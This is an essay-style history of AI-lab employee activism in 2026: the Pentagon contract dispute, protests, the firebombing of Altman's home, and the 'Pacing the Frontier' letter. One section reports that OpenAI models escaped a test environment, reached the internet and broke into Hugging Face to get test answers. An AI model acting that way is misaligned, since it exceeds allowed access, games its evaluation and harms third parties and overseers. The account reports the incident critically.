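On Monday 2 March, the day before the protest, OpenAI announced new contract wording under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The ban covered personal data that the government buys from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) quoted Altman as writing that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday".

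Within hours of Friday's announcement, Amodei sent his staff a 1,600-word memo, which the news site The Information published on Wednesday 4 March. He wrote that OpenAI had accepted terms Anthropic refused mainly because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses". He estimated that the safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives Amodei's technical reasons. A model cannot tell whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether its data concerns Americans, and a user can often get past its refusals by lying. Amodei also described an offer of screening software from Palantir, the contractor through which Anthropic served the military. He thought Palantir had assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed soothing. Amodei therefore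 knew at first hand that contractors offered safeguards partly to calm staff, but not why OpenAI had signed. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said it wasn't working with Palantir on defence.

On Thursday 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone. He wrote that it had been "a difficult day for the company", that the memo did not reflect his careful views, and that its assessment was out of date. He did not address its claims one by one, so it is unclear whether he still believed the one about placating employees.

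OpenAI did not mention employees as a reason in its account. It said that the military needed good AI, that its own safeguards were now ready for classified work, and that it hoped to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry. It had asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. It said Monday's additions were meant to make its principles "as clear as possible".

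These explanations are compatible, since Altman could have wanted a contract for OpenAI's stated reasons and wanted red lines in it because his staff would revolt without them. The timing suggests that staff had some influence on Friday's version. Altman promised the red lines in a memo to employees on Thursday evening, after more than 40 of them had signed the letter but before there was a deal for customers to be angry about. He promised them again at Friday's meeting. But he also wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" in these limits, and nobody has published evidence of what he would have accepted if fewer employees had objected.

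By Monday OpenAI was under pressure from many sides, and the new contract wording is the best evidence of what led to the change. During a public question session on X on Saturday night, critics asked what would stop military agencies from buying Americans' phone location data and analysing it with ChatGPT's technology. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work with the government, replied that the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though she said that the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance. Two days later the contract language explicitly covered purchased data. Sceptical questioners, lawyers and journalists had identified that gap, which customers could not do by deleting the app.

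OpenAI may have acted quickly because of pressure from customers. Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in the App Store before OpenAI revised the deal, and Altman conceded on Saturday that "the optics don't look good". He later said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Kahn thought that some of the executives' weekend effort was aimed at their own employees, and The Decoder attributed the revision to backlash from both employees and the public. Both groups were reading the same criticism on the same days, so their influence can't be separated. Tuesday's protest came too late to have affected Monday's wording. The chalk messages came early enough, but critics on X were already making the same demands in more detail.

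OpenAI gave up less than the announcement suggested. Lawyers and employees told the Financial Times that words such as "intentional" and "deliberate" could still permit surveillance that the government described as incidental. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the changes on Tuesday, and an OpenAI official said on Wednesday that they were still negotiating safeguards. Staff, customers and critics did not persuade OpenAI to give up the contract, whereas Google's staff had persuaded Google to give up Maven. Google still had a Pentagon contract of its own.

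### "A gullible bunch"

In his memo, Amodei also said he thought the public had seen through OpenAI's account, but he worried about "how to make sure it doesn't work on OpenAI employees", the people campaigners were trying to reach. He called them "sort of a gullible bunch" and blamed selection effects, meaning that the people who would believe Altman were the ones who had chosen to work there.

Amodei's leaked memo calling OpenAI staff "gullible" was awkward because many of them had publicly taken his side a few days earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that people broadly sympathetic to Anthropic objected for this reason. Amodei's published apology did not mention OpenAI's staff. Much of it was directed at the Pentagon, and he emphasized how much Anthropic and the Pentagon had in common.

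The insult did little visible damage to the alliance. On Monday 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the government, and within hours more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, submitted an amicus brief, which lets people outside a case give the court their views. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the whole industry, which was a reason to sign whatever they thought of Amodei.

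The brief was also safer for OpenAI's employees to sign than the first letter. Altman had publicly opposed the supply chain designation, and another OpenAI official said the company was working to have it removed. The signers asked a court to restrain the government and made no demands of their employers.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) described the case as touching on "an important public debate". According to a passage quoted in *sbaumohl's Shortform*, Lin cited a brief by "37 individuals working on AI technology", who said that the government's actions would "chill professional debate" about the risks of frontier AI. This is rare written evidence of employees influencing an official decision, but the brief was a supporting point,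 and Lin cited a group of investors for a similar purpose. She relied mainly on the government's own attacks on Anthropic's "rhetoric", "ideology" and "arrogance" as evidence of retaliation against the company's speech.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic again. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". A narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’* (2026).

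### Kalinowski's resignation

On 7 March, two days before the lawsuits, Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI over the Pentagon deal. She had joined from Meta in November 2024 and worked on robotics hardware. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would keep talking to employees and others who had strong views.

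Her resignation came four days after protesters had chanted for people to quit, but she gave no sign that they had influenced her. She objected to how quickly OpenAI had acted, and she rejected much of what the chant implied. She expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team" and pride in what they had built (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). She thought AI had an important role in national security and planned to keep working on robots.

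OpenAI did dispute her seniority. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) included a company statement that Kalinowski had not been head of all robotics and was not a researcher. Her resignation was polite and left OpenAI little else to dispute. Three days after she left, Nolan could name no other employee who had resigned over the deal, reporting only that OpenAI had lost "at least one".

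### Praising one company to shame another

For a few days Anthropic was a convenient example for OpenAI's critics. It had refused the same demand from the same customer, so OpenAI could hardly say that refusal was impossible. Praising Anthropic also rewarded it for taking a commercial risk and pointed unhappy ChatGPT users to an alternative. OpenAI's employees were apparently comfortable with the comparison, since those who signed the letter were making it themselves.

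Praise may also have made it harder for Anthropic to back down. Amodei's investors wanted him to settle with the Pentagon, and some blamed the dispute on his ego and poor diplomacy. But one person briefed on the matter told Reuters, as The Decoder reported, that he could no longer give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers" who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. If so, outside admirers and staff limited what Amodei could concede. Campaigners could not have gained that benefit by condemning Anthropic along with the other AI companies.

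The objection is that the public credited Anthropic with more than it had done. mayaakim says the public believed that one company had acted on conscience and the other for money. Yet the US military was using Claude in its war with Iran while people were praising Anthropic. The company had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms, and Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them. While apologising for the memo, he offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it found a replacement. Mulligan also said that Anthropic's classified models ran with some of their usual safeguards reduced or removed, but she was defending a competing contract.

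A campaigner could avoid some of this by praising the refusal without praising the company. The chalk outside Anthropic came fairly close, because it addressed one decision on the day of the deadline. The boycott did not, because customers could reward the refusal only by using Anthropic's product. Several of the protesters outside OpenAI had what Platformer called an "unshakeable loyalty to Claude". Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to about $19 billion in a few weeks, but business customers provided about 80% of that revenue, so the boycott probably explains only a small part of the rise.

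For people who oppose killer robots and surveillance, that may be an acceptable trade. It is much worse for anyone who wants frontier training to stop, because the money that left OpenAI went to another company training frontier models. Nothing in the dispute required Anthropic to slow down. The two limits its new admirers praised restricted how the military could use Claude and did not affect how powerful the next version would be.

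## Spring 2026: marches on the labs and the attack on Sam Altman's home

On Saturday 21 March, protesters rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices, then marched to OpenAI and xAI. Three weeks earlier, strangers had chalked praise for Anthropic's "courage" outside the same offices. The campaign group Stop The AI Race (2026), organised by Michaël Trazzi, had announced the march. The protesters wanted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab did the same. Trazzi pointed out beforehand that Anthropic had removed its own commitment to pause from its responsible scaling policy.

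Turnout was modest. Trazzi had expected about 140 people and thought the march would be the largest AI safety protest yet in the United States. The organisers' event page later listed 189 people as having gone, but that probably counts registrations. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" for the television station KGO. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and described it as mostly earnest white men.

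The marchers made a demand of three named chief executives and asked nothing of employees. They marched on a Saturday, when fewer staff would have been at work. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Nate Soares of MIRI gave speeches. According to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), former AI lab employees marched too. If any current employee spoke to the crowd or responded publicly, it attracted little notice. Some of the marchers plainly knew the industry well. One sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the OpenAI board's reason for firing Altman in 2023 that OpenAI's staff would have understood better than most passers-by.

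A chief executive could easily accept the demand and carry on training models, because the promise would take effect only once every competitor had made it. The organisers said Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already "taken the first step", referring to his tentative answer at Davos. Trazzi expected enforcement to follow the promises. Transformer's writer doubted that such hedged demands could ever draw a large crowd.

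After the March protest, a man tried to burn down one of the buildings on its route. By September, Trazzi was asking AI company employees to march as well.

### The firebombing

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI affidavit supporting the federal charges, describes what investigators believe happened on 10 April. At about 3:37 a.m. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

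Officers also found a three-part document, and Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. In the first part he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that since he was urging others to kill, he "must lead by example". He listed names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

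If the document is his, fear of extinction from AI was almost certainly part of the motive. The prosecution and defense disagree about his state of mind. The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and described someone who "understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. His public defender, Diamond Ward, described a young man with a history of autism and mental illness who was in an acute crisis. These accounts are partly compatible, since a person can be psychotic and still have got his beliefs from real books and arguments.

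He did have a thin link to a campaign group. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat service, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Fortune (2026) quoted a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence and that he had no other involvement with the group. Villalobos names no campaign group. Anyone can join a public server, so his presence there shows what he was reading, not that anyone directed him.

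Police have considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. A housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and Maxwell mentions nothing that connects the caller to a campaign.

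Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which sends a defendant to treatment instead of trial. Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, reported that his lawyers were not pursuing it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August.

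Within two days of the firebombing, police also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house. They released both while the investigation continued, and reportedly found no connection with Moreno-Gama.

### Who took the blame

Campaign groups condemned the firebombing quickly. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Elmore told Fortune that she was flying to Washington to prepare for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and faced questions about the attack when she landed.

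People outside the movement were more divided. Transformer collected comments from Reddit and Instagram users who admired the attacker or asked how to pay his bail. Many Americans had similarly cheered the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. Moreno-Gama's admirers mostly seem to have resented billionaires, while people who shared his fear of extinction condemned him.

Altman responded with a blog post that included a photograph of his family, which he hoped might dissuade "the next person" from attacking their house. He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was less conciliatory. He blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", the industry's name for people who expect AI to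 end in catastrophe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Lehane had some evidence for his claim. Posts on a Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Transformer's writer, who supports a larger movement, conceded that burning down a chief executive's house might look like the lesser evil to a radicalised young man who believed the book's title. Unlike most campaigners, those in AI safety tell their followers that everyone's life is at stake.

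But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also warned that AI could cause human extinction when they signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, so if the warning itself encourages violence, OpenAI, Lehane's employer, helped to spread it. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have spent decades describing a threat to civilisation without oil executives suffering the attacks one might expect. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. One attack, allegedly by a man in a psychotic episode, cannot show how the warning affects the many other people who have heard it.

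The criticism is much stronger when a speaker names a target and an act than when they only say that a company is endangering people, which leaves open what people should do. Transformer reports that John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, once said on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs to "burn them down". The Center for AI Safety had recently hired Sherman to direct its public engagement, and it ended the arrangement when the clips surfaced, a little over two weeks after he started. Sherman expressed regret and claimed to have meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down, but listeners could not be expected to work that out.

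### Why the flank research does not carry over

In the radical flank experiments, a moderate group gained slightly when compared with a separate, recognisable radical group. The firebombing was unlikely to have the same effect, because Moreno-Gama belonged to no radical group that could serve as the contrast. Some commentators online called him a "PauseAI activist", which linked him to one of the moderate groups and left it having to explain itself. Simpson and colleagues had warned that this kind of confusion could reverse the benefit.

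The harms also fall on different people. Trazzi and the other hunger strikers put their own health at risk, and a company loses a morning's work to a blockade. Security staff met Moreno-Gama at OpenAI at five in the morning, and they presumably had no say in how the company trained its models. Violence also brings in the police and the courts, and may change how the authorities treat other campaigners. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), U.S. attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. PauseAI also wants to change public policy, but by lawful means, and groups like it have good reason to keep the distinction obvious.

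Employees are a separate audience from the public. Someone who reads about an attack may find it appalling or funny and go back to their day, but OpenAI's engineers learned that a man had come to their office wanting to kill anyone inside. There had been an earlier alarm in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat against its employees from a man associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but it could not find the man and had alerted security at the major labs. PauseAI US condemned the reported threat.

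The most likely effect of this fear is that lab employees will be less willing to talk to campaigners. The DeepMind employee who told Trazzi during the hunger strike that extinction was more likely than not had to stop on the pavement and talk to a stranger. After the April attack, a sensible OpenAI employee might walk past, and colleagues might think worse of anyone who stopped. The attack also gave staff who already disliked the campaigners a respectable reason to ignore them. Ashforth and Kreiner's theory of dirty work predicts that staff will close ranks in this way.

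The attack may not have had this effect, though. It gave employees who already feared extinction no reason to change their estimate of the risk, and three months later more than a thousand lab employees signed a letter asking for a way to slow AI. The letter shows that employees were still willing to raise the subject, but not whether the attack delayed the letter, put off some signers or made no difference. Without a survey of the same staff from before and after 10 April, any account of how the attack affected their attitudes is a guess.

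### Condemning companies afterwards

Campaigners could have concluded that they should tone down their rhetoric, as some of the people who blamed them evidently wanted. The argument for doing so deserves an answer. If an unwell man can misread any accusation, careful speakers have some duty to consider how their words will sound to him.

But a rule against strong criticism would let any violent person silence a cause by claiming to act for it. It would also protect companies from judgement on decisions that affect everyone, at a time when Altman was calling the fear justified. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Washington Post there was a real risk of many people in AI safety being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Transformer argues that organising gives angry people something to do with their anger. That evidently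 does not work for everyone, since Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's server for two years and still allegedly used a firebomb.

The best argument against violence also follows from the movement's own analysis, and campaigners could make it more often. They say that competition drives the labs, which is why Trazzi's marchers asked for a promise that would bind every lab at once. On that view, killing one chief executive would frighten the company and put a successor in charge, but the race would continue. Campaigners who talk as if a few wicked men were the whole problem make this argument harder to explain.

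The rules that groups adopted were fairly basic. Stop The AI Race pledged that its march would be nonviolent, and PauseAI already banned derogatory remarks. The Center for AI Safety enforced its own standard when it parted with Sherman.

Employees who are thinking of talking to a campaigner probably care most about whether anybody will publish their name or come to their home. The March march went only to offices, and its demand named only chief executives. An engineer can walk past a protest at work, but a crowd at their home involves their family and, since April, is likely to look like the start of something worse. Names matter because Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying a list of them. Junior staff did not decide to remove the pause commitment from Anthropic's policy. A campaigner can attack that decision as harshly as they like, and Amodei for leading the company that made it, without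 identifying anyone who works for him.

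## July 2026: more than a thousand employees ask for a way to slow AI

In July 2026, three months after a man tried to burn down Sam Altman's house, 867 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public request for a way to slow AI down. Another 267 signed anonymously. Their employers had given them reasons to worry in the preceding weeks.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call outright for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, because each generation could help build the next faster than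 people could.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had relaxed some of their safeguards. The models found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. By OpenAI's account, the models were fixated on a narrow goal and nobody had told them to attack anyone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it with the test.

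Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board after the staff revolt of 2023, as saying that the company should share "far more details". OpenAI later arranged for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved and publish their findings.

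### One request

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on Tuesday 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In about 160 words, the signers made a single request, for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately ...". They did not ask their employers for anything.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the signers what the letter's website called "organizational support". Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight. Adler is a former OpenAI researcher who criticised the race between the labs after leaving (Fortune, 2025). Encode is a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. Joshua Achiam, who had publicly objected to OpenAI's treatment of Encode, signed the letter.

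Outside campaigners organised the letter and employees signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it once it was out, and Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had also helped to shape its wording.

A copy of the list saved on GitHub on launch day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman and Demis Hassabis are not on it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed later, according to Notebookcheck.

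Many of the lab employees who had argued with campaigners in 2025 signed, including Neel Nanda, Leo Gao, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, Drake Thomas and Joe Carlsmith. So did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired in October.

### What the numbers show

Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of the 1,134 launch-day signatures, or 47%. That evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated signing rates using the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

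| Company | Signers in the saved launch-day list | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Trask got the numerators by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which could pick up a few extra mentions, but the counts are close enough to the saved list that this hardly matters. The denominators are a bigger problem because LinkedIn misses people without a profile and includes anyone who claims to work at a company. Google's denominator is roughly the size of its DeepMind division, but some signers worked elsewhere in the company, such as a security chief in its cloud business. If the denominator is Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, about 0.1% signed.

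The staff totals also include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers. Some of them signed, though most signers with a listed job were engineers or researchers. If only a third of OpenAI's staff did technical work and every signer came from that third, 10% of the technical staff would have signed. The one-third figure is a guess, because nobody has published the breakdown. The rates also don't distinguish people who refused to sign from people who had not heard of the letter by the first evening. The number of signers reached 1,224 a day later, and Willison later gave it as 1,324.

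In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. In July 2026, 330 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", fewer than half as many, though the company was about 14 times as large. But staff in 2023 had money and jobs at stake, whereas employees lost nothing by ignoring the 2026 letter. Voluntary signatures from a small share of staff may be better evidence of what people believe than near-unanimity under pressure.

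"Pacing the Frontier" attracted about three and a half times as many people from OpenAI as the February letter on military AI had two days after it appeared, but only a third as many from Google. Google's staff have opposed military contracts since Project Maven, and people across the company could care about that issue. Fear of AI that builds its own successors is probably concentrated in the teams that work on such AI.

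In 2024, all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter stayed anonymous. About half the signers of the military letter withheld their names, and fewer than a quarter did in July. Signing had evidently become safer, at least when the company agreed with the letter. One OpenAI employee signed under his real name, but the organisers chose to list him by his online pseudonym, "roon".

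### "Pace", not "pause"

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and concluded that it was "decent by the standards of 2024" but still played down the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, calling the statement the most important open letter in years. He thought it would have lost signatures if it had said more.

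The statement begins by saying that AI could help create a much better future, but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it, and nobody would start a joint statement with the bridge's benefits. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was the weakest.

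Soares was happier with the warning that follows, and called it solid. It describes "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers did not say what might happen once people lost control.

The next sentence begins "To realize AI's potential" and says that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Soares thought the opening phrase treated AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He suspected the public would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signers meant machines replacing humanity. He also thought security measures would be useless against AI rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that security and oversight are necessary but not sufficient, and that people who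 accept the need for them can learn about their limits later. He admitted the vagueness was deliberate and defended it.

Soares proposed saying instead that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that sentence and thought the word "may" ought to make it acceptable, but he was sure that "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories.

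The signers then said that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down by itself. Michaël Trazzi's marchers had used the same reasoning in March when they asked for a promise that would bind every lab. This reasoning also made the letter easy for a chief executive to sign, because it describes the companies as trapped and does not criticise their behaviour.

The request begins by "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares took this as an attempt to pretend that somebody had the problem under control. Mowshowitz thought the phrase was aimed at the White House and meant to present the request as an extension of existing policy. His reading seems more likely, because Nolan reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting the release of frontier models and had forced Anthropic to suspend two of them for several weeks.

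The signers asked for the means to use "pacing", but not yet for it to be used. Unlike the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023, pacing has no length or starting date. This let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, commented that the world might soon want an international slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant redirecting more research and development towards safety, not doing less of it. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the effort but wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing meant.

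The letter also did not mention extinction, the risk that lab chiefs had named when they signed the 2023 statement. It described the danger more mildly, but it proposed the beginnings of a remedy, which the 2023 statement did not. Amodei has now signed both, but no statement signed by many lab leaders both names the risk of extinction and proposes a remedy.

### Whom harsher wording would have lost

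Seventy of the launch-day signers added public comments, which are a fair test of Mowshowitz's claim. Roughly nine had clear reservations about slowing AI or about how governments might do it. Danny Sawyer, a senior researcher at Google, thought pacing "could do more harm than good" without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised during a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he worried about companies shaping regulation to suit themselves and about governments using powerful AI.

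Others wanted more than the letter requested. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Luke Bennett, another Anthropic manager, thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

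Song and Sawyer would almost certainly not have signed a demand to stop, and Song was one of Meta's most senior signers. But most signers who voiced doubts in their comments objected to the remedy, worrying about a badly designed mechanism, an advantage for China or too much power in a few hands. Hardly any thought the letter exaggerated the danger. Blunter language about the risk might therefore have lost fewer signatures than a stronger demand. Soares may be right that the letter's language about the risk was too timid, and Mowshowitz may be right about the demand. The evidence is limited because only 6% of signers commented, and they were self-selected. The organisers also had to satisfy company officials, and perhaps a White House that talk of extinction would have put off.

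The public may have missed the letter's distinction between preparing an option to slow AI and demanding a slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explained that the letter was not a call to stop. But ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) dropped the distinction in their headlines.

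### How campaigners used it

On 29 July a supporter of slowing AI circulated a template email for Americans to send to their senators and representatives. It accurately described the employees' letter as a call to prepare to slow AI, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. But it also asked for an international agreement to end the AI race, which the signers had not requested. The supporter told people not to worry much about the details, reasoning that congressional staff would just record another message in favour of AI regulation.

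On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and before the letter appeared, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems. He later linked the letter to his bill. He could use the signatures to support the bill even though the letter had not endorsed it.

Some campaigners were more careful. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that he had talked to many of the signers and "they don't want a pause". Elsewhere he said that the letter almost seemed "like a call for help". Tyler Johnston leads the Midas Project, another nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He said the agreement across bitter rivals was a warning that people should heed. Neither used the occasion to condemn the signers.

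Researchers also began to suggest what the tools might be. Tim Fist, quoted by Mowshowitz, wanted the government to start by learning to monitor frontier development and enforcing its export controls on advanced chips. MIRI had studied how to check what a data centre is computing, and found that if a company reports enough information about a calculation, someone else can repeat it and get exactly the same numbers. An inspector could in principle use this to catch a company that claimed to have slowed down but was secretly training a new model. MIRI wants a complete halt, but this work gave it something useful to offer employees who wanted only the option to slow down.

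### Why they signed

Campaigners had been arguing for a coordinated slowdown for more than three years, and some of them organised this letter. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the conservative Stanford Review, presented the letter as part of a premeditated effort by effective altruists. Wang pointed out that Hedley had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and worked for a foundation that took $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Wang also traced some of Encode's money to donors associated with the movement.

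These connections show who ran the campaign, but not that it changed what the signers believed. Collecting more than a thousand signatures takes coordination. None of the 70 commenters mentioned a protest, boycott or campaign group as a reason for signing.

The Hugging Face incident is a more plausible trigger for the letter. OpenAI disclosed it a week earlier, and it alarmed people inside and outside the labs. But only one commenter mentioned it by name, Meta data engineer Walker Smith, who called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". The statement does not mention it either. It is about AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic had raised in June, so the idea for it probably came before the breach. The breach more likely added signatures and gave journalists a reason to pay attention.

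The commenters wrote most often about speed and competition, and several described changes in their own work that they did not need protesters to point out. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of training Anthropic's models, said that the models did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, used to write code with Claude's help and now gave it instructions and let it run the experiments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI posted on X that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

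By the test used for earlier episodes, outsiders influenced whether there was a letter, because two nonprofits organised it. Nobody has shown that outside pressure changed what the signers believed, and their experience at work is a more direct cause. Years of campaigning may have helped make such worries respectable, but that is hard to separate from the effect of chief executives expressing the same worries.

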